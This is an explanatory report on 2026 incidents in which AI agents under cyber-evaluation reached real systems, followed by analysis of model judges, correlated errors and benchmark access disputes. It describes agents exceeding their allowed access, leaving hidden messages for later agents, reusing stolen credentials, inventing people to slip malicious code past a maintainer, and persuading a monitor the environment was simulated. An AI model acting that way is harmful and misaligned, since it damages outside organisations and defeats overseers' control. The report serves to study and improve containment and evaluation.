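OpenAI had several chances to prevent the attack. In May, agents in training runs left notes for one another in the repository and reached the internet through it. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm, which staff traced to an ExploitGym run, but they let the run continue. In early July, the agents' heavy use of the repository crashed it. Staff then discovered that someone had gained administrator rights over it. They took it offline, closed the routes they knew about and resumed testing on 7 July. Within two days, agents had a new message board and a new way onto the internet.

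Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these events as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI says that the people in charge of incident response did not yet understand the importance of the message board, and that the research model had been in training while the earlier board was open. The model may have learned from that earlier board that a shared repository can carry messages, in which case one isolation failure helped cause the next.

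Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken into its systems. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether its own data was safe. On 19 July an alarm alerted OpenAI to other activity by its agents, inside its own network. The following day OpenAI's staff found stolen Hugging Face credentials and asked the company to revoke them. According to Willison (2026), *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI learned that its agents were responsible for the break-in when Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked the credentials.

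### Irregular and its customers

OpenAI disclosed its case on 21 July. Two days later Anthropic began to search its past hacking tests for signs that its Claude models had reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs. A Claude model had broken into real systems in six of them, affecting three organisations in total.

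All six runs took place in test environments from Irregular, a company that tests the hacking skills of new models for several large developers. Anthropic told Claude in the prompt that it was in a simulation without internet access, but Irregular's machines were connected to the internet. Claude did not have to break through any barrier, and according to Anthropic, neither company knew about the connection.

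In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software registry. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. An unreleased research model broke into another company but stopped once it concluded that the target was real.

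Anthropic at first considered these cases closer to an operational failure than a model failure, because Claude had repeatedly described its surroundings as simulated. In a later assessment, Anthropic withdrew much of that explanation. Its researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original run and added evidence that the systems were real. The model acknowledged more often that it might do harm, but it generally continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Telling an agent in the prompt that it has no internet access is therefore a poor substitute for blocking its access, and may even encourage it to treat real computers as part of the exercise.

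While collecting transcripts for an independent investigation by METR, Anthropic found an incident that the first search had missed. In January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had also attacked real systems during a test from the same contractor.

OpenAI's models also broke into a real website in an Irregular evaluation, separately from the Hugging Face attack. Irregular informed OpenAI on 29 July, according to OpenAI (2026). As before, the fictional target shared its name with a real domain, and the models were told in the prompt that there was no internet access. OpenAI's description of the break-in draws on Irregular's own investigation.

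Meta's case became public in early August. Mann reports in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* that Muse Spark 1.1 entered a company's internal systems and changed them. Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular and said it was still investigating, according to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026).

Google confirmed its case only in September, after the Wall Street Journal had reported it. Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* reports that a Gemini model entered the systems of three companies during a test that Irregular ran in May. The model guessed a password at a company with the same name as the fictional target, and found credentials for the other two in public repositories. Google says Gemini stopped by itself each time.

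Irregular was involved in the Anthropic, Meta and Google cases and in one of OpenAI's. It had no reported part in the Hugging Face attack, which started on OpenAI's own computers. *Addressing Recent Incidents*, published by Irregular, attributes all the disclosures by Irregular's customers to one issue in a single test scenario. Irregular's engineers had invented a company name and checked it, but missed a little-known website with the same name. Internet access was open by mistake, and in a small number of runs the models targeted the real site.

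Anthropic's account doesn't fit this description well. Each of the three incidents it first disclosed involved a different fictional scenario, and a coincidence of names cannot explain a malicious package in a public registry. A critic named Woodward raised a similar objection, telling The Record that "a shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident". The distinction affects the remedy, because checking company names more carefully would have prevented only some of the attacks, while closing the connection would have prevented all of them.

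Irregular published its explanation in mid-August and said it had waited for all relevant customers to comment publicly. Google did not comment until five weeks later. Irregular also acknowledged that its own audit was unfinished, so its count of what went wrong may have been incomplete.

Irregular's customers typically want results within 48 to 72 hours, which leaves little time to examine a complicated environment. The company also argues that some tests need internet access to be realistic, because real attackers use it.

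### The UK institute's open test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models, in which agents had to break into a simulated network and find a flag. AISI deliberately gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

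In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several people to persuade the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI has found no real-world harm, but says that in several cases only an alert human prevented it.

The sandbox protected the institute's other computers, but AISI relied on the agents to respect the limits of their task when dealing with outside systems. According to OpenAI, the prompt listed the networks the agents could attack and some systems they had to leave alone, but did not explain what they could use the internet for. AISI writes that such instructions had not seemed necessary for models with alignment training, and that it did not reconsider the risk quickly enough as models became more capable.

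In some runs, an error in the prompt made the task look impossible within the rules. The situation in ExploitGym was similar, and some of the Claude models at Irregular also turned to a real target after failing to reach the intended one. But agents in the UK test sometimes broke the rules even when they had all the information needed for the intended solution. Fixing broken tasks would remove one common cause of this behaviour, but it would not make open internet access safe.

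On 28 July, three days after the test began, the institute's security staff noticed unusual data leaving one of its machines. They stopped all the runs within about an hour. They noticed the data through general network monitoring, since nobody was watching the test itself as it ran.

### Shared infrastructure

| Case | Who ran the test | Infrastructure | Assumed barrier | Who noticed, and after how long | What changed |
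|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, July | OpenAI | OpenAI's research computers, with a shared package repository | No internet, no contact between agents | Hugging Face announced a break-in on 16 July; OpenAI identified its agents on 20 July, nine days after the break-in began | OpenAI withdrew the test, removed the repository from its research environment and restricted outgoing traffic |
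| Anthropic, January to July | Anthropic with Irregular | Irregular's | No internet | Anthropic, about three months after the earliest of the first three incidents and seven months after the January one | More monitoring, and security requirements for partners |
| OpenAI at Irregular | Irregular | Irregular's | No internet | Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July; delay unknown | Irregular paused the tests and added safeguards; OpenAI promised to review outside testing |
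| Meta | Irregular with Meta | Irregular's | No internet | Irregular says it told affected developers in late July; delay unknown | Irregular's repairs |
| Google, May | Irregular | Irregular's | No internet | Irregular says it told affected developers in late July, about two months later | Irregular changed its testing process after working with Google |
| UK institute, July | AISI | AISI's | Agents would stay within the task; the sandbox would protect AISI's systems | AISI's security staff, after three days | Tighter network controls, live monitoring, and checks that tasks have a solution |

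One contractor's mistake exposed four developers. A simple calculation shows what sharing does to the risk. Suppose that any test environment has a 5% chance of an unnoticed open connection. If four developers build separate environments and make their mistakes independently, the chance that at least one has the fault is

1 − 0.95⁴ ≈ 18.5%

while the chance that all four have it is 0.05⁴, or about six in a million. If all four use one contractor's environment, both chances are 5%. Sharing makes it less likely that anything goes wrong, but when something does, it affects everyone. Developers also lose a useful warning, because four separate environments would probably have behaved differently and somebody might have asked why.

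A shared contractor can also spread a fix quickly among developers. Anthropic told Irregular about the problem on 27 July. Irregular informed OpenAI two days later and says all affected developers knew by the end of the month. With separate contractors, each developer might have had to find the problem itself.

Sharing can do similar damage inside one company. At OpenAI, the repository connected sandboxes that were supposed to be separate, as well as tests run at different times. OpenAI reported that on 19 July, agents based on another research model found material that earlier agents had left in the repository and used it to regain administrator rights. An evaluator who replaces the sandbox after every run but keeps the surrounding services may therefore pass one agent's discoveries to the next.

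The same thing happened over the public internet in the UK test. The runs were separate on the institute's machines, but one agent left messages and accounts on a public code-sharing site, and later agents found and used them. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access token that another developer's agent had left there.

Shared responsibility also made errors easier to miss. Anthropic wrote the sentence in the prompt saying there was no internet access, and Irregular controlled the network that was supposed to make it true. Anthropic says either company could have tested the connection beforehand or read the logs more carefully. Each could reasonably have thought the other had done so.

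After a failure of this kind, the organisation that made the mistake often has the logs needed to explain it. Irregular investigated its own environments, and Anthropic carried out its first review with Irregular. OpenAI and the UK institute each led the investigation of their own case, although OpenAI let METR and Redwood examine part of the evidence, for a period that it chose. A contractor has an obvious interest in describing the fault as narrow and already repaired, while a developer has an interest in blaming the contractor.

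Developers can reach unwelcome findings when they investigate themselves, as Anthropic's harsher second assessment shows. But Anthropic discovered its fourth incident because it had to assemble transcripts for an outsider. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with access to the models and their training data.

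### How often isolation fails

The published rates vary widely. Irregular says that incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations. Anthropic's first search found six runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500. In the UK test the proportion was 10 in 122, or about 8%. In that test, Mythos 5 acted outside its task in nine of 43 runs (21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35.

These figures measure how often an agent did something harmful, under very different circumstances. Every agent in the UK test had internet access and a hard task, and some found help that earlier agents had left behind. Anthropic's total covers every run in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet, including many in which Claude had little reason to try. None of the figures measures how often isolation fails, because a sandbox with an open connection produces no incident to report if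 the agent never tries it. Estimating that rate would require testing the connections in a random sample of environments, whether or not an agent had misbehaved there.

The number of undetected attacks is equally uncertain. Two of the organisations that Claude attacked had noticed nothing until Anthropic contacted them. After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts from many kinds of tests and training. A filter selected 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the search found nothing else as serious. This is fairly strong evidence against a large number of similar undetected attacks, but weaker evidence against a few that are hard to recognise, because AI reviewers can make the same mistakes as the agents. In a separate experiment, a new monitor that reads a model's reasoning missed the Mythos 5 attack because it accepted the model's arguments that the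 environment was simulated.

The public also depends on each organisation to disclose its incidents. Google argued that it did not need to announce its case because its safety checks had worked as intended, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026). Other developers may have had no incidents, not looked for them, or chosen, like Google, not to announce them. In an August letter about the Meta case, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) called for federal rules on testing and containment and a duty to disclose such failures.

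## Experiments on AI models as judges of other models

Anthropic had Claude review 9.2 million transcripts, far more than its staff could have read, to look for break-ins the company had missed. The agents in those transcripts were also Claude models. Evaluators often use an AI model as the grader, or "model judge", because it is cheap and fast and can apply a written standard to any kind of work. But a model judge may share the blind spots of the agent it assesses, or favour that agent's work.

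### How a model judge works

In the coding example, the outside body may have a model judge read the transcript. The evaluator writes a prompt that describes the task, defines a failure (reading a file of expected answers, for instance) and asks for a verdict in a fixed form, and the harness adds the transcript. If the transcript is too long for the judge, the evaluator splits or summarises it and may lose a command that is crucial to the verdict. The judge writes its reasons and a verdict, usually pass or fail or a number on a scale, and a program turns the verdicts into a score. In another common format, the judge compares two pieces of work and picks the better one.

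The agent writes much of what the judge reads. If the agent changed a test and wrote that the test was faulty, the judge reads that excuse along with the evidence. This is how Anthropic's monitor missed the Mythos 5 attack.

Experiments on deliberate evasion have had mixed results. In August 2025, METR replicated a Google DeepMind study and reported in its *Notes* that Claude, GPT and Gemini models all struggled to evade monitors that read their reasoning. Two months later, METR researchers reported that small models could learn to hide a second task from larger monitors, although harder hidden tasks were easier to detect.

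The judge and the agent can be related in several ways. If they have the same weights, they are one model with two sets of instructions, and a mistake built into the weights affects both. Models with different weights may still have learned the same errors from overlapping training text. Two models from one developer usually have more in common, including training methods and human feedback about what a good answer looks like. The developer also controls the judge, and could alter it or train the agent on its verdicts.

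### Does a model favour its own text?

Self-preference is a model's tendency to rate its own output above that of other models or people. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) tested for it in GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, all long out of date. The models summarised 1,000 news articles from each of two collections that already had human-written summaries. Each model then compared pairs of summaries, one of them its own, and picked the better one. In a separate test, it was asked to identify its own.

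GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 all favoured their own summaries, most strongly when the alternative was written by a human. GPT-4 identified its own summary 73.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Swapping the order of the two summaries reversed GPT-4's preference in 25% of cases, GPT-3.5's in 58% and Llama 2's in 89%, so the researchers averaged the results for both orders. If an evaluator skips this step, the results may mostly reflect the order of the summaries.

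Panickssery and his co-authors suspected that the models preferred their own summaries because they recognised them. They trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 further on examples from 500 articles, after which both recognised their own summaries more than 90% of the time. Across the retrained models, self-preference rose with self-recognition, roughly along a straight line. Models trained on unrelated tasks, such as counting vowels or picking the longer summary, fell on the same line.

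The researchers call this initial evidence for their explanation and do not claim to have proved it. They also cite earlier studies that used other texts and found contrary results. In one, GPT-4 showed less self-preference than GPT-3.5, and in another, GPT-4 recognised fables it had written less than half the time.

### One's own text or better text

A model that prefers its own summaries may do so because they are better. Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge that they had no independent measure of quality, but two of their results are relevant to this possibility.

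The first uses both models in each pair as judges. Suppose GPT-4 prefers its own summaries to Llama 2's in 70% of cases. If Llama 2 applied the same standard, it would prefer its own in 30%, and the two figures would total 100%. In the experiment, the total was above 100% for each pair, so better writing by one model cannot explain the whole preference. Different style preferences still could, because if each model writes in the style it rates highest, both will favour their own work even if neither recognises it as its own.

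In the other test, the researchers told the judge who had written each summary, sometimes falsely. On one of the two collections, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched to whichever summary was labeled as their own. Because the text had not changed, neither quality nor style can explain the switch. However, the effect was not clear on the other collection or with Llama 2. An evaluator also would not normally tell the judge who wrote each text.

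*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) uses a cleaner design, based on questions with known answers: mathematics problems, factual questions and short programming tasks. Eleven models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 3 billion to 72 billion parameters, compared their own answers with those of seven other models. The researchers did not tell the judges which model had written each answer, and showed them each pair in both orders. The main analysis included only pairs in which exactly one answer was correct. A judge that prefers its own answer in such a pair is right if that answer is correct, and Chen and colleagues call the preference harmful if it is wrong.

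Most of the self-preference in strong models was legitimate. When the largest Qwen model chose its own answer to a mathematics problem in these pairs, it was right about 97% of the time. Models that solved more problems were also better judges, with correlations of 0.71 to 0.90 across the three kinds of task.

The same Qwen model judged much less accurately when its own answer was wrong and the other model's was correct. It chose its own answer in 86% of these pairs in mathematics and 73% in factual questions, compared with 55% and 52% over all pairs. The 97% and the 86% are compatible because a strong model is seldom the one that is wrong. Suppose that in 100 pairs its own answer is correct in 96 and the other model's in four. If it chooses its own answer in all 96 and in 86% of the other four, it chooses its own answer about 99.4 times, and that answer is correct in 96 of them, or about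 97%.

Harmful cases of self-preference may have less to do with authorship than the term suggests. A model that got a problem wrong will often still judge its answer correct, and might choose the same wrong answer whoever had written it. An experimenter could test this by replacing the judge's answer with another model's text that makes the same mistake. If the judge chooses that text just as often, it is failing to recognise the mistake rather than favouring its own work, and hiding the author's identity or rewording the text would do little good.

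The practical problem for an evaluator is similar under both explanations. A judge with the agent's weights is least reliable on the tasks the agent gets wrong, which are the tasks where a score most needs checking. But Chen and colleagues give a reason to choose such a judge, since the best available judge of a difficult task is likely to be a model that can do it. An evaluator testing the most capable agent on the market may have to choose between a strong judge related to the agent and a weaker, unrelated one.

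Both experiments used short texts, and the newer one used models from 2024. A transcript of several hundred commands contains more detail to overlook and more of the agent's own explanations. To test self-preference on transcripts, an evaluator could give agents the tasks described earlier that can't be passed honestly. A program could identify which agents had cheated, and the evaluator could then count how often judges from the same developer and from other developers missed it. Published self-preference experiments don't yet provide such figures for agents as capable as those of late 2026.

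### When two judges make the same mistake

An evaluator may add a second judge to catch what the first one misses. How much this helps depends on whether they miss the same things. Suppose that each judge misses a share q of the real failures, and let ρ be the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always miss the same cases. The share that both miss is

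P(both miss) = q² + ρq(1 − q)

The first term is the result for independent judges, and the second is the covariance, the extra overlap from shared mistakes. If each judge misses 10% of failures, two independent judges both miss 0.1² = 1% of them. With a correlation of 0.5, both miss 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 5.5%. Out of 1,000 real failures, the first judge misses 100. The second judge would catch 90 of these if it were independent, but catches only 45 with a correlation of 0.5.

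Further judges may add almost nothing. A correlation of 0.5 arises, for example, if all judges give the same verdict on half of the failures and err independently on the other half. If each judge misses a share q of the failures, the share that all n judges miss is then 0.5q + 0.5qⁿ.

| Number of judges | All miss, if independent | All miss, if half the failures produce the same verdict from all |
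|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.5% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.05% |
| 5 | 0.001% | about 5% |

In the last column, the figure never falls below 5%, however many judges the evaluator adds.

Researchers have mostly measured shared mistakes on multiple-choice questions. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) compared 37 models on more than 12,000 questions with ten options each. All 37 models got 160 of these questions wrong. If they had picked among the nine wrong options at random, about 23% of them on average would have chosen the most popular one. On one question, all 37 chose the same wrong answer, and on six others, all but one did. Agreement this complete can also mean that the answer key is wrong, so these seven questions are weaker evidence of shared mistakes than they seem.

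*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two models give the same wrong answer when both err. If two models both fail on 100 questions and choose the same wrong option on 70 of them, the rate is 70%. With four options per question, random errors would give about 33%. The measure excludes questions that both models answer correctly, so two models don't appear similar merely because both are good. The rate was substantially higher for pairs of accurate models, and for pairs with the same developer or base architecture. The paper concludes that as models improve, their remaining errors become more alike.

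Some of this similarity may come from the questions. If one wrong option is nearly right, well-informed models will tend to choose it even if their training had little in common, and well-informed people might too. The study mentions this as a limitation.

This measure describes whether two models make the same error when both are wrong, but not how often both are wrong, so it doesn't provide the ρ in the formula. It is no use for judges that can only pass or fail a transcript, because two such judges always agree when both are wrong.

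*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) proposes a measure that does carry over to pass-or-fail verdicts, called CAPA, for chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Here c_obs is how often the two models agree, weighted by the probability each model gives each option, and c_exp is how often two independent models with the same accuracies would agree. A κ of 0 means the models agree no more than their accuracies explain, and 1 means they agree completely. For two judges that each catch 90% of failures, c_exp is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If they agree on 91% of the failures, κ is 0.09 / 0.18 = 0.5. When the judges give only pass or fail and are equally accurate, κ equals ρ, so this pair would both miss 5.5% of failures. Even with 91% agreement, the second judge would catch fewer than half of the failures the first one misses.

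In the paper's experiments, model judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, which extends the idea of self-preference. A judge may therefore be biased even if it is a different model from the one being assessed.

### Models that rate or build their own assessments

Developers increasingly publish figures on how much AI speeds up their own research, which raises the same problem at the scale of a whole company. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that revealing this effect takes direct evidence from inside AI companies because public benchmarks can't show it. In September 2026 Anthropic published such evidence, an R&D Automation Index which estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic disclosed that its own models made the ratings.

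A small bias could not explain a rise this large. But a rating model may credit Claude with leading work that a person directed, especially if it relies on Claude's own account. A newer rating model could also raise the index by giving Claude more credit for the same work. Anthropic could check for both problems by having people, an older Claude model and another company's model rate one fixed sample.

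OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents' success rate rose between March and October from 23% to 46% on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Success ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code that serves models to users. This breakdown is more informative than the overall rate, which can rise because agents improve or because staff give them more of the work they already do well. The tasks and estimates are OpenAI's own, and outsiders cannot rerun them. Outside access doesn't fully solve this problem. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for example, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

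Independent evaluators also use models to build their measurements. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a comparison between agents and people in a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate how much human work past improvements had required, and also interviewed two of the contest's most active contributors. Both methods gave about 16 hours for each 1% gain in speed, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

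A high estimate of human effort makes every agent in the test, including the two other Claude models, look like better value. If the true figure were eight hours, people would cost half as much, and the budget at which agents stop being cheaper would be lower. The agreement with the interviews is therefore useful, but two people's memories are weak evidence, and METR calls the figure very uncertain.

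Designing a test is harder to delegate to a model. In the tests by Kinniment and colleagues, METR's staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful. Newsroom America nonetheless reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar" on these tasks, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. An evaluation can apparently meet METR's standard in part and still not be worth running. In another task, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Model judges are thus weakest on work that no program can check, where evaluators need them most.

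Models can be more helpful for examining tests that people have designed. In a METR study published on 16 November, investigator agents explored 19 alignment evaluations and 36 capability evaluations. The researchers found that recent models increasingly distinguish the two kinds, often because an environment looks fake or a task looks like a trap. An evaluator can use such findings to make its tests more realistic, and can check each suggestion itself. Letting the assessed model repair the harness or write the grading rules is riskier, because an error there could change every score, and a reviewer model with the same weights might miss it.

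### Remedies

One remedy is to use a judge from another developer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* supports this, finding that models from different developers shared fewer errors. Its results give no reason to expect those models' errors to be independent, particularly when both models are accurate. If changing developers lowered the error correlation ρ from 0.5 to 0.3, two judges that each miss 10% of failures would still both miss 3.7% of them.

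After this change, the assessed developer no longer controls the judge. But if the judge runs on a rival's servers, the rival receives the transcripts and the secret tests they contain. An evaluator can avoid this by running an open-weight judge on its own machines, though that judge would probably be less accurate.

A panel of AI judges may be less accurate than its best member. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) gave 15 models multiple-choice questions on law. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. The weaker models tended to make the same mistakes, so their errors did not cancel out and they outvoted the best model.

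At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, so a panel may be more useful for finding doubtful cases than for deciding them. If people reviewed every question on which the models disagreed, a unanimous wrong answer would escape review on at most 1.6% of questions. But if 15 judges each independently raised a false alarm on 2% of honest transcripts, people would have to review about 26% of the honest ones (1 − 0.98¹⁵). The 98.4% figure also comes from questions about legal knowledge, so it may be quite different for transcripts.

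Longer reasoning can improve a single judge. Chen and colleagues found that judges favoured their own wrong answers less often when they reasoned at length before giving a verdict. This helps most when the judge could find the right answer with more effort, but longer reasoning can't supply knowledge the judge lacks.

Human-labelled checks address the problem more directly. People read a sample of transcripts and record which ones contain a failure, and the evaluator then counts how many of these the judge missed (m) and how many honest transcripts it wrongly flagged (f). If the judge flags a share r of all transcripts, an estimate of the true failure rate is

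p = (r − f) / (1 − m − f)

With r = 12%, m = 10% and f = 2%, the estimate is 0.10 / 0.88, or about 11.4%. The evaluator needs a separate value of m for each agent, because the judge may be more lenient towards some of them. Suppose two agents each cheat in 10% of their runs, and the judge misses 10% of the cheating by the first and 30% by the second, which is a model related to the judge. Ignoring false alarms, the judge will report rates of 9% and 7%, so the related model will appear to cheat less.

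These checks require a lot of reading. If people identify 100 failures and the judge missed 10 of them, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 17%. If only one transcript in 20 contains a failure, people have to read about 2,000 randomly chosen transcripts to find 100 failures. Tasks that can't be passed honestly would supply known failures with less reading, but only of one kind.

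The human standard also has to match the purpose of the test. METR found that software project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the repairs by recent agents that passed the automatic tests of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of real software faults. This shows that an automatic score can differ greatly from the judgment of the people who would use the work. It doesn't mean that half of the passes were false, because some of the rejected repairs may have fixed the fault but fallen short in other ways.

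Publishing the judge's prompt has less experimental support. Outsiders could see from the prompt whether the evaluator swapped the order of answers and what counted as a failure. If they also had the transcripts, they could run them through another judge, but they would need the exact version of the original judge to reproduce the score. A developer who knows what the judge looks for could also train an agent to satisfy the prompt. An evaluator can limit this by publishing the prompt after the test and writing a new one for the next agent, although scores from different prompts are harder to compare.

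## Cases in which developers had access to the test or its data

In November 2024 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, announced FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems with unpublished answers. On 20 December OpenAI announced its model o3 and reported that it had solved about 25% of the problems. The best earlier result was 2%. The public did not know that OpenAI had paid for the problems and had access to the solutions.

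### FrontierMath

On the day of the o3 announcement, Epoch added a line to its FrontierMath paper thanking OpenAI for its support, but did not mention OpenAI's access to the benchmark. A January 2025 LessWrong post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, drew attention to the arrangement. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known who the sponsor was, although they had signed confidentiality agreements and followed instructions not to discuss the problems by email.

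Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch replied under the post that this had been a mistake. He wrote that the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing OpenAI's funding and access, and that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then set out the terms. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It could see the problems and solutions, except the solutions to a planned set of 50. Epoch could test any model and publish the results, but needed OpenAI's written permission to show the questions to anyone else.

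Epoch also needed permission to name OpenAI publicly. It asked before the November announcement and received permission shortly before o3 came out. The contract kept Epoch from naming OpenAI to contributors but allowed it to tell them that an AI company was sponsoring the work. Epoch told some of them this, but many heard nothing about the sponsorship.

Besiroglu described the held-out set as if it already existed, but Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, said it was still in development. Glazer believed OpenAI's result, but The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* quotes him as saying that Epoch could not vouch for it until it had tested the model on that set. When the 25% figure was reported, nobody outside OpenAI could check it on unseen problems.

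The verbal agreement covered training, but a developer can benefit from a test without training on it, by scoring many trial versions of a model and keeping the design choices that raise the score. Several commenters on the LessWrong post made this point. OpenAI denied using FrontierMath data to guide the development of o1 or o3, and nobody has shown otherwise.

A later result gives some evidence on whether access helped. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* covers an extra set of research-level problems, 48 of them private. OpenAI has 28 of these with their solutions, and Epoch holds out the other 20. Over two runs, OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved five of the held-out problems (25%) and three of those OpenAI had (11%) at least once. This is the opposite of the pattern expected if access had helped, but with only eight successes the difference could be chance. If access made no difference and both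 groups were equally hard, five or more of the eight would be held-out problems about 18% of the time.

The held-out problems may also be easier. Epoch could allow for this by comparing OpenAI's model with one from a developer that has seen neither group:

advantage = (S₁ − H₁) − (S₂ − H₂)

The estimated advantage is (S₁ − H₁) − (S₂ − H₂), where S and H are success rates on the shared and held-out problems, 1 is OpenAI's model and 2 is the other developer's. Suppose OpenAI's model solves 40% of the shared problems and 30% of the held-out ones, and the other model solves 35% and 33%. The estimated advantage is then (40 − 30) − (35 − 33) = 8 percentage points. Epoch could publish these four rates for every major model without revealing any problems, but there are so few problems that only a large advantage could be distinguished from chance.

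Epoch AI's benchmark page, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, now discloses that OpenAI funded the benchmark and has "exclusive access to a subset" of it.

### Arena

Arena is a website where anyone can enter a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. It started in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, and its operators later renamed it LMArena and then Arena. They turn the votes into a ranking with the Bradley-Terry model, in which each model i has a strength πᵢ and

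P(i beats j) = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ)

Arena reports these strengths in points. On the usual scale, a model with a 100-point lead wins about 64% of the decided votes, and one with a 10-point lead wins about 51%.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed two million of these contests, covering 243 models from January 2024 to April 2025. Many of the researchers work at Cohere, a developer whose models Arena ranks. They disclose this and say they began the study after noticing that one of Cohere's models appeared in fewer contests than its proprietary rivals.

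"The Leaderboard Illusion", a 2025 paper about Chatbot Arena, found that developers could test several unreleased versions of a model under false names, see the scores and publish only the version they preferred. Meta had 27 such versions on the site in March 2025, just before it released Llama 4, and Google had 10 between January and March. Choosing the best of several noisy scores inflates the published score even if all the versions are equally good.

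To measure how much a developer can gain by keeping only its best score, the researchers entered two identical copies of a small Cohere model without telling Arena. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. Arena replied that the margins of error overlap and the gap is ordinary noise. That is correct, but a developer who may discard the lower score still benefits from the noise. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1,097 and 1,059, though some of that gap may be a real difference in quality.

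The size of the effect is disputed. Singh and colleagues report two inconsistent results from their simulation, a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. Arena objects that the result depends on how much variation the researchers assumed between versions. From its own analysis, Arena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which shrinks towards zero as people vote on the released model. New votes correct for luck, but they can't correct for a version that suits Arena's users better than other people, because the new votes come from the same users.

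Arena listed a version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick model that differed from the one the public could download. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said that Meta should have made it clearer that the listed version was customised for human preference. Arena then added the public version and promised to update its rules.

### What the Arena data was worth

Developers that host their own models also receive the prompts. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. Developers with more versions on the site receive more data. When Cohere went from one version to three, its share of the prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

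The researchers measured how much Arena data helps by training three copies of a small model that differed only in how much of their training data came from Arena. They compared the copies with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 prompts taken from Arena, with GPT-4o as the judge. They also ran MMLU, a general test of knowledge.

| Arena data in training | Wins on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
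|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, but general knowledge did not improve. Arena objects that ArenaHard uses a fixed set of prompts and a model judge, so the result is not direct evidence of how people vote on the site. The experiment still shows that a developer can greatly improve a model's results on prompts like these by training it on similar ones. It does not show that OpenAI, Google or Meta did so, or how much a far larger model would gain.

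Other disagreements are partly about wording. Arena says open models make up 40.9% of the activity, not the 8.8% it attributes to the study. But the study counts fully open-source models (8.9%) separately from models with only open weights (29.7%), which together make up 38.6%. Arena also denies having an unstated policy of letting selected developers test in private. It says that every developer could test multiple versions and that it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in 2025. LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* did describe anonymous tests of unreleased models before the study appeared, but Arena promised in its reply to state explicitly that developers may test multiple versions, which suggests that the old wording had left this unclear.

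### What Arena changed

LMArena (2025) put that permission into its September 2025 policy. It also began marking scores as preliminary until the released model had enough votes, and began publishing a list of retired models. The study had found that LMArena had quietly stopped showing 205 models, compared with 47 on its official list.

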